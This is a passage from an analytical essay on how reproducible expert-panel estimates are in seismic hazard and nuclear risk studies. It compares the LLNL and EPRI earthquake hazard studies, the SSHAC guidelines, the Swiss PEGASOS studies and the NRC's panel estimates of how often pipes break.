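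EPRI used six teams of earth scientists instead of the eleven individuals. Team members could argue over the evidence before their inputs reached the analysts. This difference alone could make EPRI's uncertainty look smaller. For example, averaging within teams of four would halve the spread of the answers even if nobody became more certain.

The two groups were not independent. The US Department of Energy (DOE) had to choose between the studies for its own nuclear sites, so it had a working group examine them. DOE's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992) notes that the studies overlapped in their experts and in the inputs those experts gave. Anyone who served on both would have made the results more alike, so two panels with no members in common might have differed more. The computer programs did not cause the gap, because they gave similar results when analysts used exactly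 the same inputs, according to DOE's *Basis For Recommendations* (1992).

### Medians close together, means far apart

For each site, both studies reported a median, a mean and percentiles for the yearly chance of exceeding each level of shaking. Most comparisons use a peak acceleration of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, which is about the level at which shaking can start to cause damage.

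The medians were fairly close. DOE's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992) divides LLNL's median by EPRI's at each site, first with all of LLNL's experts and then without ground-motion expert 5, who had an unusually large effect on the results.

| Sites | Middle site, all experts | Average of sites, all experts | Middle site, without expert 5 | Average of sites, without expert 5 |
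|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.67 | 2.78 | 1.06 | 1.69 |
| On rock | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.02 | 1.29 |
| On soil | 1.68 | 3.59 | 1.24 | 2.30 |
| All except Gulf Coast | 1.62 | 1.99 | 1.01 | 1.22 |

At the middle site, LLNL's median was 1.67 times EPRI's. A minority of sites, mostly on soil or near the Gulf Coast, had much larger ratios, which raised the average. Chance alone could explain a ratio of 1.67, since it typically produced a twofold gap in the earlier example with nine experts per panel.

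LLNL's estimates were higher at site after site, but this consistency adds little evidence of a real difference because the same people supplied the inputs for every site. One expert with a high model could raise all 69 estimates at once, so the 56 comparisons are closer to one independent comparison than to 56. Expert 5 seems to have had this effect, because the ratio at the middle site falls to 1.06 without that person. Expert 5's model also fitted recorded eastern earthquakes particularly poorly at low frequencies, which gave analysts a reason to doubt it. Still, they singled out this expert after seeing the results, and many panels have a member whose removal would narrow a gap.

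The means were much further apart. In *Imperfect science*, Hanks (1997) puts the difference at two orders of magnitude or more in several cases. LLNL's mean was generally above its 85th percentile, so a few very high estimates accounted for most of it.

The width of the two distributions explains much of this. DOE's *Approach Selected* (1992) gives the ratio of the 85th percentile to the median at 0.2g as about 3.5 for EPRI and 11.2 for LLNL, or 7.2 without expert 5. If the distributions were lognormal, the mean would follow from this ratio:

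mean / median = exp(s²/2), where s = ln(85th percentile / median) / 1.04.

EPRI's mean would then be about 2 times its median and LLNL's about 15 times. With the 1.67-fold difference in medians, the means at a typical site would differ 12-fold, or about threefold without expert 5. The real distributions were not exactly lognormal, and the hundredfold gaps at some sites require longer tails or larger differences in the medians. But the calculation puts LLNL's mean at the 88th percentile of its distribution, which fits what DOE's working group found.

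At a typical site, the two studies nearly agreed on the median estimate of the hazard but disagreed widely about its uncertainty. The mean depends on that uncertainty, so a regulator who uses the mean would get different hazard estimates from the two studies.

### The search for a cause

The NRC paid LLNL to investigate, and in 1987 Bernreuter, Mensing and Savy published a comparison, *Seismic Hazard Characterization of the Eastern United States*. A National Research Council panel that later reviewed the episode summarizes the three causes identified in the comparison. LLNL and EPRI had set different minimum earthquake sizes to count. Lowering the minimum adds many more earthquakes, though most of them are too weak to matter. The two studies had also used different ground-motion models, and only LLNL had adjusted its estimates for the ground beneath each plant.

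The National Research Council panel pointed out that these causes explain why the answers differed but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Even after the causes had been identified, both organizations published their main results in 1989 with the means still far apart.

By March 1991, LLNL and two consulting firms had examined the studies in detail, though only at a few sites. DOE's working group concluded from their work that the studies differed mainly in how the experts assessed uncertainty and whether they understood it. Hofmann (1993) similarly warns in *Probabilistic Fault Displacement and Seismic Hazard Analysis Literature Assessment* that experts who don't have to justify their opinions fully may produce distributions much broader than the historical or geological record supports.

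EPRI's inputs were questionable too. One of the consultants compared them with the historical record and suggested that some EPRI teams had underestimated how often earthquakes happen. In some cases, EPRI's zone around a plant had no earthquakes above magnitude 5. The true hazard could therefore have been higher than EPRI's estimate, and lowering LLNL's figures to match EPRI's would not necessarily have made them more accurate.

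LLNL ran a new study of Savannah River, a DOE site in South Carolina, and treated uncertainty more carefully. Its draft mean hazard at 0.2g was about an eighth of the earlier estimate. DOE's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Draft New Production Reactor Probabilistic Seismic Hazard* (1992) lists the main influences on the result. Expert 5 had switched to a different model, although this mattered little on Savannah River's deep soil. The experts had treated uncertainty about ground motion inconsistently, and narrowing the range lowered the mean by 30 to 50%. Some seismicity experts also seemed to have overstated their uncertainty about how often earthquakes occur.

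### Asking the same experts again

In 1992 and 1993, LLNL questioned its seismicity and ground-motion experts again, using a new procedure. According to Sobel, the main fault of the old procedure was that the seismicity experts had to estimate a and b, with an uncertainty for each. This produced very wide ranges for the rates of large earthquakes.

Suppose an expert knows from records how often a zone produces earthquakes above magnitude 4 but is unsure of *b*, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Extrapolating to magnitude 7 covers three units of magnitude, so the logarithm of the rate has a standard deviation of 3 × 0.15 = 0.45. But *a* is the logarithm of the rate at magnitude zero, far below anything in the records. If the analyst holds *a* fixed and varies *b*, the extrapolation covers seven units, and the standard deviation is 1.05. The median rate is the same in both cases, but the mean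 is 1.7 times the median in the first and 19 times in the second. The form of the question has raised the mean elevenfold, although the expert's beliefs are the same. An analyst can prevent this by correlating *a* and *b*, but few people could judge by intuition how strong the correlation should be.

In the new procedure, LLNL sent each seismicity expert graphs of recorded earthquakes alongside the rates implied by the expert's earlier answers. It then interviewed each expert in person, asking for a median and bounds on the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes, one small and one fairly large. Every expert's uncertainty narrowed considerably at all magnitudes, while their preferred values hardly changed.

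The ground-motion experts attended a workshop on the latest research. LLNL then asked them directly for the shaking they expected at particular magnitudes and distances, such as magnitude 5 at 10 kilometers, and merged their answers into a composite model. In tests, the composite and the individual experts' models gave the same hazard, so the merging itself did not lower the estimates.

At 0.2g, the mean hazard fell by a factor of between 5 and 30, depending on the site. The new earthquake rates accounted for a factor of about 5, and the new ground-motion estimates for a factor of between 1 and 10. The table summarizes Sobel's revised distributions for the first five plants in alphabetical order, giving the number of times per million years that the peak acceleration would exceed 250 cm/s², about a quarter of gravity.

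| Plant | Median | Mean | 85th percentile | Mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 17 | 73 | 114 | 4.4 |
| Beaver Valley | 18 | 71 | 123 | 3.9 |
| Bellefonte | 36 | 79 | 142 | 2.2 |
| Big Rock Point | 7.5 | 23 | 41 | 3.1 |
| Braidwood | 10 | 24 | 48 | 2.4 |

The mean is now below the 85th percentile at all five sites, but it still depends a good deal on the upper tail. Bellefonte's median is about twice Arkansas's, yet their means are almost the same.

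The National Research Council panel said that the gap between the LLNL and EPRI means had shrunk from orders of magnitude to small factors, and considered this satisfactory given the other uncertainties. This may be generous for the worst sites, where the means had been 100-fold apart. Even a 30-fold reduction there would leave a factor of about 3, and a fivefold reduction a factor of 20. Sobel found the largest remaining differences at soil sites and at sites with few earthquakes.

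The panel also attributed the original gap to the way LLNL and EPRI had elicited their inputs. This is convincing for the earthquake rates, because the experts' preferred values did not change while the mean hazard fell fivefold. It is less convincing for ground motion, because the experts had also heard about new research and some may have changed their minds. They could also have known by then that EPRI's figures were much lower than theirs. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, the report that set out the SSHAC guidelines, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) blame both the inputs and the procedures, and say that nobody could account for all the differences. Yet the most important conclusion in their abstract is that results differ for procedural rather than technical reasons, which is more than the LLNL and EPRI evidence alone can support.

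### The panel or the protocol

The re-elicitation used the same panel with a different protocol, so it tested whether the results were robust to the elicitation method. It showed that changing the method could move the mean by a factor of 5 to 30, enough to account for much of the gap with the EPRI study.

The LLNL and EPRI studies used different protocols and different panels, so the gap between their results reflects the combined effect of both and does not show how much the choice of experts contributed. That contribution could have been small, or it could have been large and partly offset by an opposite effect from the protocols. The best available hint comes from the calculations without expert 5, which suggest that, with only five ground-motion experts, replacing one could change LLNL's median by more than half and its mean several-fold.

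An earlier LLNL panel makes a better comparison. Bernreuter and Minichino's *Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1982) describes a study of the nine oldest plants east of the Rockies. The study began in January 1979 with a questionnaire to ten experts. Several others had declined to take part, so the membership depended partly on who was free or willing. As in the later study, LLNL calculated results from each expert's answers separately before combining them.

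In 1984 Bernreuter and colleagues compared the later study's interim results with the earlier study's at four sites: Millstone, La Crosse, Braidwood and Limerick. They made the comparison once using only the experts who had served on both panels, and once using everyone. With the same people in both studies, any difference must come from changes in their opinions or in the method. Any further difference when everyone is included comes from the change in membership. The EPRI comparison had no equivalent way to separate these causes.

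Even so, this was not a strict test of reproducibility. The panels shared members, and LLNL had meanwhile switched from single estimates of the hazard to full distributions. The experts also hadn't finished their feedback rounds.

### What the disagreement meant for the plants

The NRC's staff wanted the mean frequency of core damage from all causes to stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The studies roughly agreed on the medians, but the NRC could not simply switch to them because its target was for a mean.

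*Summary of September 21, 1989 Meeting with NUMARC* (Kenneally, 1989), which records a meeting with an industry body, shows how this affected individual plants. The industry's consultants calculated how strong an earthquake each plant would have to withstand for its mean frequency of core damage from earthquakes to be 2 in 100,000 per year. They expressed this strength as the acceleration of a structure that vibrates five times a second. Nearly every plant needed to withstand less than 0.4g with EPRI's mean hazard, but most needed to withstand more than that with a version of LLNL's mean that appears to leave out one ground-motion expert. A plant built to withstand 0.4g would therefore usually have met this target with EPRI's figures but not with LLNL's. The consultants also tried weighting the two studies equally, although they used EPRI's mean and only LLNL's best estimate.

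DOE's standard for its own sites, *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves at Department of Energy* (1992), started from the two medians and multiplied by a correction factor to approximate a mean, rather than using either study's mean. This made the estimates more consistent from site to site. But the factor has to reflect how wide the uncertainty is, and LLNL and EPRI disagreed about that.

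In 1992, the NRC proposed that the yearly chance of shaking stronger than a new plant was designed to withstand be lower than the median chance for existing plants. Because the LLNL and EPRI studies ranked the sites similarly, an applicant could use either one, as long as the limit came from the same study. Keaton (1993), in *Comments by the Association of Engineering Geologists*, quotes the draft guide's limits for the same standard as 1 in 10,000 with LLNL's method and 3 in 100,000 with EPRI's, a difference of about a factor of three.

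The association objected that opponents of a plant could hire experts with more cautious opinions than the applicant's, and that licensing would become a contest between the two groups. It wanted the NRC to keep the older approach, in which geologists identify the largest credible earthquake and ignore how often it happens. But that approach also depends on experts, and the NRC noted in its proposal that experts using it often gave very different estimates of the largest earthquake to consider.

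The NRC later adopted a median of 1 in 100,000 per year as its reference level, based on 29 sites. NRC's *Issue 199* records that by 2004 the figure for those sites appeared to have risen to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because scientists had developed new ground-motion models. That increase is larger than the difference between the LLNL and EPRI medians at most sites. The two partly overlapping panels had nearly agreed in the 1980s, but they had drawn on the same limited knowledge of how the ground shakes in the eastern United States. The NRC, DOE and EPRI eventually sponsored a single model of the region's earthquake sources to replace both studies.

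## Repeated hazard studies under the SSHAC guidelines

The NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to reconcile the LLNL and EPRI estimates. Around the time the committee began work, LLNL traced the difference between them to how it had questioned its experts, and the sponsors gave the committee a broader task. The revised charter, quoted by the National Research Council, required the committee to define a method so precisely that different organizations could apply it independently and get comparable results.

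### A panel that represents a whole field

The committee's solution was to change what a panel estimates. In *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) ask the panel to represent the whole community of informed scientists, which is also the aim of the NRC's elicitation guidance. The phrase "center, body, and range" refers to the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and the distribution's limits. If two panels described the same community correctly, their results would match even if their members held different opinions.

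The committee distinguished four kinds of consensus.

| Type | What the experts agree on |
|---|---|
| 1 | A single model or value |
| 2 | A single probability distribution for the value |
| 3 | A distribution that represents the panel |
| 4 | A distribution that represents the whole community |

Suppose half a panel thinks the largest possible earthquake in a zone is magnitude 6.5 and the other half thinks it is 7.5. They may never settle the question, but they could easily agree that informed seismologists are evenly split. The committee aimed for this kind of agreement and thought it might be the easiest to reach.

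Each expert first acts as an evaluator, weighing all the available models and giving a personal estimate with its uncertainty, and then as an integrator, estimating the distribution for the community as a whole. A technical facilitator/integrator, usually a group of two or three people, runs the workshops, interviews the experts individually, and produces the final distribution. Experts with a favorite model can defend it in front of the panel, but panel members are supposed to judge models rather than promote them.

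The facilitator tries to create conditions that justify giving every expert equal weight. According to Budnitz and colleagues, the experts must be equally credible, equally informed, and either independent of each other or about equally dependent. People who read the same papers are never independent, so the facilitator makes sure that everyone has seen the same data and heard the same arguments. This should increase agreement between separate panels, as long as they all have access to the evidence. It will also narrow the spread within each panel, but the grant-review experiments showed that this spread is a poor guide to agreement between panels.

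The method's treatment of outliers shows most clearly how it could make results less dependent on the panel. One earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale would occur throughout the northeastern United States. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give this view a weight of one-fifth. But if the panel agrees that only one in a hundred seismicity experts would hold it, the facilitator can reduce its weight to one-hundredth.

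Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a damaging earthquake at 1 in 10,000 and a fifth, an outlier, puts it at 1 in 100. With equal weights, the mean is about 1 in 480. A second panel without an outlier would give 1 in 10,000, about 21 times lower. If both panels know about the outlier's view and give it a weight of 1%, both arrive at about 1 in 5,000.

This works only if the panels judge the community's opinion similarly. If one panel thinks that one expert in twenty holds the unusual view, its mean rises to about 1 in 1,700, three times the other panel's. The National Research Council, in its review of the guidelines, was not sure that experts can assess the views of the whole informed community on every relevant issue. Experts' impressions of what their colleagues think probably depend on which colleagues they know.

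The facilitator's discretion is another weakness. Budnitz and colleagues blamed some of the trouble in earlier studies on rigid formulas for combining answers, which the sponsors had chosen in advance. They let the facilitator combine answers by judgment and, in rare cases, reduce an expert's weight or remove the expert. The National Research Council thought that judgment might be at least as valid as a formula. But two facilitators who use judgment can get different results from the same answers, which could not happen if they applied the same formula. This variation adds to the panel-level term τ, which recruiting more experts cannot reduce, and it is hard to reconcile with a charter that required an unambiguous method.

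The committee had little evidence that its method would give stable results. The National Research Council had urged it to document how it had learned lessons from earlier hazard studies, but the only such studies the committee cited in its final report were LLNL's and EPRI's. The committee also tried out its procedures at workshops, and the experts at the second ground-motion workshop reached a broad consensus. This consensus impressed the Council, but it was within a single group.

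### Assurance without a second panel

The guidelines define four levels of study. At Level 1, a small team works mostly from existing data and models. At Level 2, the team also consults outside specialists. At Level 3, a larger team holds three formal workshops: one on the data, one for debate between supporters of rival models, and one where the team defends its preliminary model. At Level 4, several experts or teams make their own assessments, and the facilitator/integrator combines them. Cost and effort increase most between Levels 2 and 3. NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* treats Levels 3 and 4 as equivalent ways to give a regulator confidence.

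The 2018 target is the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations", so the team now has to decide which interpretations are defensible and exclude the rest, rather than estimate what the community believes. The NRC rejects giving a very low weight to a view the team considers indefensible. In the example above, a team that excluded the outlier's view would get 1 in 10,000, and a team that found it barely defensible might still get 1 in 5,000. The result therefore depends more directly on the team's own judgment than it would if the team only reported the community's views.

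The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the target, and adds that such a test would make the study unnecessary. Assurance comes from following the process and a peer review panel's endorsement.

A second panel could still provide a disproof if its distribution differed from the first panel's by much more than chance would allow. The NRC says the original guidelines were meant to make the results of different studies more consistent, and consistency can be measured without knowing the true hazard.

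Under the SSHAC guidelines, peer reviewers follow the study from beginning to end, attend the workshops, challenge the preliminary model, and then write a closure letter to the sponsor. They can catch a team that has overlooked a dataset or failed to justify a weight. They are much less able to tell whether another team would have weighted the same models differently, because they make no estimate of their own and have heard the same debates as the team. The NRC also requires enough documentation for an outsider to reproduce the hazard analysis, but the outsider would start from the team's own judgments, so a match would confirm only that the calculation was done correctly.

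Finding enough people for an independent second panel could be difficult because the same specialists appear repeatedly in this field. Kevin Coppersmith, for example, was a member of the original committee, co-wrote the NRC's 2018 guidelines, and worked on the Swiss and Idaho cases described below. A sponsor that wanted two panels would have to stop the organizers from drawing both from the same group, or the comparison would make the method look more reproducible than it is.

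### Repeated estimates for the Swiss nuclear plants

Between 2000 and 2004, the operators of Switzerland's nuclear plants sponsored PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of their four sites. It had four teams for earthquake sources and five individual experts for ground motion, according to NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012). The four teams worked within one project, with common data and workshops, so they were not replicate panels, and any influence that moved all of them together would not have shown up as a difference between them. Nagra, the country's cooperative for radioactive waste disposal, published the results in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (2004).

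Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen plant, criticized PEGASOS before its report was public. In *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*, Klügel (2005) argued that the SSHAC procedures can seriously overestimate the hazard in places with few earthquakes, because nothing limits how uncertainties accumulate. The preliminary PEGASOS results failed every benchmark test in Klügel's review.

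Uncertainties can accumulate across inputs and raise the mean hazard. Suppose the hazard is the product of five independent inputs, each lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural logarithms. The mean is then 1.25 times the median. If the experts on every input are cautious and double their stated uncertainty to 0.6 without changing their best estimates, the mean becomes 2.5 times the median, so the mean hazard doubles.

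In the lecture *Expert Judgement Methods* (2005), Klügel added that agreement among many people does not indicate that they are right. Klügel wanted experts' probabilities to meet Roger Cooke's principle of "empirical control", which requires that observations could, at least in theory, contradict them. Klügel also complained that PEGASOS and the Swiss Seismological Service had used different reference conditions for rock, which made their results difficult to compare.

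Musson, Toro, Coppersmith and seven colleagues (2005) defended the study in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*. They dismissed the benchmark tests as separate hazard calculations based on varying and often questionable assumptions, and wrote that the differences between the results had no particular significance. They also called some of Klügel's arguments about uncertainty misconceived.

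Musson and colleagues make the stronger argument about the tests, since recalculating with other assumptions can show that the result depends on them but not which answer is wrong. Their argument does not settle whether the experts had overstated their uncertainty, as LLNL's experts had. A second PEGASOS panel could not have settled that either, because procedures that inflate uncertainty would have inflated it for both panels.

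The operators paid for a second study, the PEGASOS Refinement Project, which ran from 2008 to 2013. The Swiss Seismological Service completed a new national hazard model in 2015. The Swiss nuclear regulator then built a hybrid from the Service's model of earthquake sources and the refinement project's models of ground motion and soil. *Robustness and Stability of PSHA Results* (Renault, 2017) compares all of these at one of the four sites. Renault was writing on behalf of a sponsor, as managing director of swissnuclear, the plant operators' association.

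The medians of the two PEGASOS studies were consistent, and the refinement's 5th and 95th percentiles fell inside the original range. The mean was lower, particularly for shaking at 5 cycles per second or less. Renault attributes this mainly to newer equations for predicting ground motion. A similar median with a smaller upper tail is what we would expect if Klügel's criticism were right, but also if the first panel had been properly uncertain and the operators had then paid for better data. Klügel was still not satisfied and, in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* (2016), recommended checking such studies against known historical earthquakes and deterministic models, which ignore how often earthquakes happen.

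The comparison with the national model is closer to a test of independent judgment, because the Service's experts made their own assumptions and used different methods. After Renault converted their results to the same type of rock, the means, medians and percentiles agreed very well at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. Renault concedes, though, that the Service may have benefited from the refinement, which had finished two years earlier.

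Renault's figures for the regulator's hybrid are peak accelerations with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, expressed as a fraction of gravity (g).

| Study | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, 2013 | 0.124 | 0.233 | 0.269 | 0.425 |
| Regulator's hybrid, 2015 | – | – | 0.297 | – |

The hybrid's mean is 10% higher, a small difference compared with the 3.4-fold range between the refinement's 5th and 95th percentiles. But the regulator had replaced only the earthquake sources, and most of the uncertainty came from the ground motion and the soil. The close match is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened with five other ground-motion experts.

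These differences also look smaller than those between LLNL and EPRI partly because Renault compares accelerations at a fixed frequency of exceedance, while the LLNL and EPRI comparison was of how often shaking would exceed a fixed acceleration. Frequency is roughly inversely proportional to acceleration raised to a power between 1.5 and 3.5, so a 10% difference in acceleration corresponds to a 15 to 40% difference in frequency. With a power of 2.5, a hundredfold difference in frequency would be only about a sixfold difference in acceleration.

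Renault proposes to call a new result robust if it stays within the range of the old one, and to treat changes above 20% as significant. The first criterion favors imprecise studies, since almost any new result will fall within a wide enough range. Renault also accepts that another equally qualified group would get a "slightly different" mean from the same data. That may be true, but the Swiss studies do not show how large the difference would be, because both the data and the method changed.

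### Thirty studies compared

In *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026) collected thirty studies of individual sites, all but one for nuclear facilities. Fourteen followed the SSHAC guidelines: one at Level 1, three at Level 2, seven at Level 3 and three at Level 4.

They measured each study's uncertainty mainly by fitting a lognormal distribution to its percentiles for the strength of shaking at a given yearly frequency. The width of that distribution is its standard deviation in natural logarithms. A width of 0.5 means that the 84th percentile is 1.65 times the median. The refinement's percentiles in the table above correspond to a width of about 0.37.

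Most of the widths were between 0.3 and 0.6, with no clear pattern by SSHAC level. Level 3 studies had slightly larger widths on average than studies outside the guidelines, and their widths varied less, especially for slow shaking. But two studies with unusually large widths account for much of the extra variation outside the guidelines. One was LLNL's 1994 estimate for the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which had a width of 0.9 for peak acceleration and about 1.2 for slower shaking, even though LLNL had already re-elicited its experts. The other was a 2022 study of the Koeberg plant in South Africa. At the other extreme, a 2005 study of the Krško plant in Slovenia had a width of only about 0.1.

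The comparison matters for reproducibility because the LLNL and EPRI means had diverged largely through different judgments of uncertainty. Suppose two studies have the same median and the frequency of shaking falls with the square of the acceleration. If their widths are 0.3 and 0.6, their mean frequencies will be about 1.2 and 2.1 times the median, a difference of a factor of 1.7. If the second width is 0.9, as at Vogtle, the factor is 4.2. Studies whose widths stay within the usual range are therefore much less likely to repeat the largest differences between the LLNL and EPRI means.

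However, two panels with similar widths could still disagree on the hazard. Both could have a width of 0.5, for example, but medians a factor of three apart. Almost all of the thirty studies also differ in site, date or both, and a panel in a region with few recorded earthquakes ought to be more uncertain than one in California. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas did find larger widths in geologically stable regions, where data are scarcer.

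The comparison also does not rule out an effect of the guidelines. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest that the two groups may be alike because of strict regulation and the spread of SSHAC ideas to studies that do not formally follow them. They offer their figures as a benchmark for future studies but warn analysts against anchoring on them. If analysts adjust their uncertainty to match typical values, widths will converge even if their judgments do not.

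### Other sites with more than one study

Several of the thirty studies cover the same sites. The table gives widths for peak acceleration, except at Yucca Mountain, where the widths are for slower shaking at one cycle per second.

| Site | Earlier study | Later study | Earlier width | Later width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 1996, preliminary | 2001, Level 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Vogtle, Georgia | 1994, LLNL | 2014, outside SSHAC | 0.9 | Lower |
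| Koeberg, South Africa | 2022, outside SSHAC | 2024, enhanced Level 2 | 0.7 to 1.2 | Lower, in line with most studies |
| Hanford, Washington | 2014, Level 3 | 2015, Level 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The 2015 Hanford report is probably not a replication of the 2014 study, although it looks like a perfect one. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory prepared the 2014 study for DOE and Energy Northwest, the utility that issued the 2015 report. The 2015 figures are therefore almost certainly an application of the 2014 figures.

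Koeberg is more informative. Ten of the thirteen people who wrote the 2022 report also wrote the 2024 report, yet the uncertainty fell a good deal in those two years, so the change probably came from the more structured process, new information, or further thought. As with LLNL's re-elicitation, the way a team works seems to affect its stated uncertainty at least as much as its membership does.

At Yucca Mountain, the uncertainty more than doubled from the preliminary study to the Level 4 study. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas think this is probably because the Level 4 study characterized uncertainty more thoroughly. If so, the preliminary study's range was too narrow, and an analyst who took that narrowness as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

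The US government planned to store nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain, so it needed to know how likely a volcanic eruption was to break into the repository. A panel of experts estimated this probability in 1996, in one of the first applications of the committee's ideas, and Sandia National Laboratories published an update in 2008. This is one of the few cases in which experts have estimated the probability of the same rare event twice under a formal process, and the NRC compares the two sets of results in its 2012 guidelines. However, the two estimates are not independent. During the update, the organizers showed the experts the yearly eruption probability that their answers implied. This feedback helps experts notice mistakes, but it also lets anyone who remembers the earlier result see how far a new answer departs from it.

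The NRC now lists earlier studies of the same site as a possible source of anchoring for experts. It recommends that organizers present early hazard results only as ratios to a reference case, so that experts cannot steer toward a familiar number. This advice is also useful for replicate panels, although figures that experts already know could still influence them.

DOE requires its sites, including Idaho National Laboratory, to review their hazard estimates at least every ten years. *Development and Application of the Seismic Hazard Periodic Reevaluation Methodology* (Kammerer, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2017) describes a Level 1 study that the laboratory used to check an older estimate for two facilities. So much had changed that the technical basis of the older estimate was no longer viable, and the new hazard was higher in some cases and lower in others. The laboratory nevertheless kept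 the older estimate as its official baseline because its buildings' resistance to shaking was still adequate under the new one. It completed a full Level 3 study in 2022.

### New experts or new evidence

The difference between an earlier and a later estimate has at least three parts:

log gap = effect of different experts + effect of new evidence + effect of a changed method.

A study of reproducibility needs only the change in results caused by using different experts, but repeated hazard studies give the total change. In the Swiss refinement, the experts, data and methods may all have changed. Renault emphasizes in *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants* that the operators collected new data and that adapting ground-motion equations from other regions to Switzerland had a significant effect on the results. Renault does not report how many of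 the original experts took part again, so we cannot estimate how much of the change came from new experts.

Overlapping membership reduces the part of the difference between panels that comes from the choice of experts. In the earlier example with nine experts per panel, σ = 1 and no panel-level term, the 95% limit on the difference between two independent panels was a factor of about 8. If the second panel keeps six of the nine experts and they repeat their earlier answers, the limit falls to 3.4. Keeping the same facilitator would also hide some of the panel-level effects.

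New evidence can widen the gap between two studies or hide a difference between their panels. The ground-motion models that appeared after the 1980s raised the estimated hazard at many American sites several-fold, and would have done so even if the same experts had answered both times. But if a new panel would have estimated twice the hazard from the old data, and the new data halve everyone's estimates, the two studies will agree exactly. Panels may therefore differ by more than the change between their studies, and even a large change is not evidence that they differ.

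Sponsors updating a study could separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of choosing different experts by giving the evidence to the original panel and a new one at the same time, under the same guidelines. The change in the original panel's answers would show the effect of the evidence, and the gap between the two panels' new answers would show the effect of the choice of experts.

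## Repeated estimates in nuclear risk assessment

Separate groups have estimated some of the same inputs for PRAs, though seldom under the same protocol. For the frequency of pipe breaks, the NRC's records are detailed enough to trace several of the differences between the estimates to particular assumptions.

### Two groups estimate how often pipes break

A loss-of-coolant accident starts when a pipe or another part of a reactor's cooling circuit breaks and water escapes. NRC rules require plants to cope with the sudden, complete rupture of their largest pipe. Such a rupture is so unlikely that the agency considered basing the rules on a smaller break. To choose the size, it needed to know how often breaks of each size happen, but US plants had never had a medium or large one.

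In July 2002, a group of NRC staff produced interim estimates as a pilot. The agency then recruited a panel of outside specialists. According to NRC's *10 CFR 50.46 LOCA Frequency Development*, the agency started with a pool of 55 nominally qualified people, approached 25 of them and chose 12. NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) reports the panel's results and compares them with the pilot's. The pool of 55 was large enough to supply a second panel, which would have given the NRC a direct test of reproducibility.

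The pilot was not that test, because its protocol differed from the panel's. The staff started from the frequencies in a 1999 study by Poloski and colleagues, which relied mainly on operating records, and estimated how much each pipe system would raise or lower them over the next 35 years. The staff filled in the questionnaire without a facilitator, whereas each panel member spent a day with a team of facilitators. The panel members also compared possible failures with reference cases that some of them had worked out in detail, and they left out failures of moving parts such as valves, which the staff had included.

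The table gives both groups' mean estimates for plants that have operated for 60 years, in breaks per million years at one plant. A small break leaks 100 to 1,500 gallons a minute, and a large one more than 25,000.

| Reactor and break | Staff pilot | Panel | Panel / pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water, small | 1,500 | 1,100 | 0.7 |
| Boiling water, medium | 91 | 200 | 2.2 |
| Boiling water, large | 52 | 17 | 0.3 |
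| Pressurized water, small | 1,500 | 11,000 | About 5, without steam generator tubes |
| Pressurized water, medium | 61 | 1,900 | 31 |
| Pressurized water, large | 7.2 | 19 | 2.6 |

The ratios for large breaks depend on whether one matches the categories by break size or by leak rate, because the groups related leak rate to pipe size differently. The table uses break size. Matching by leak rate would raise the ratio for large breaks in pressurized water reactors from 2.6 to about 20.

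Chance differences in membership can explain some of these gaps but probably not the 31-fold one. For all but the smallest breaks in pressurized water reactors, the arithmetic mean of the panel members' estimates was 5.9 times the geometric mean. If the estimates were lognormally distributed, their standard deviation was roughly σ = 0.82 in log10 units. Nine members answered the questions on these reactors, and if the staff group was about as large and disagreed as much, the 95% limit on the gap between the two groups is a factor of 5.7. Adding a panel-level term of τ = 0.3 raises the limit to about 13, still well below 31. By the same calculation, the three gaps for boiling water reactors are well within the limit.

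The NRC attributes the larger gap mainly to the panel's more thorough assessment of one kind of damage. Hot water in these reactors can slowly crack certain alloys under stress, and inspectors had recently found such cracks in the nozzles through which the control rods enter the vessel. The pilot's starting point probably contributed too. Poloski and colleagues had estimated 30 medium breaks per million years, and the staff, who were asked to adjust that figure, doubled it. Nearly all of the staff's estimates were two to four times the 1999 figures. The form of the question may have affected the results as much as the choice of experts did, as in LLNL's first earthquake study.

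The panel's own estimates for the present day were also close to the 1999 figures, within a factor of four, in every category except medium breaks in pressurized water reactors, where they were 21 times higher. The NRC found the general agreement a little surprising, given how different the methods were. But the two sources were not independent, because the panel had studied much of the same operating experience and one of its members, William Galyean, had co-written the 1999 study.

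Even with the 31-fold gap, the pilot's estimate of 61 per million years is well within the panel's 90% range, which was about 8 to 2,900 for breaks of medium size or larger in plants that have operated for 40 years. A PRA would still give very different risks depending on which of the two means it used.

### Four analysts, five pipes

Before the panel answered its questionnaire, four of its members calculated break frequencies for the same five pipes, three in pressurized water reactors and two in boiling water reactors. They worked from the same specification of the materials, the loads and the kinds of damage to consider. NRC wanted the exercise to show the panel how much estimates could vary.

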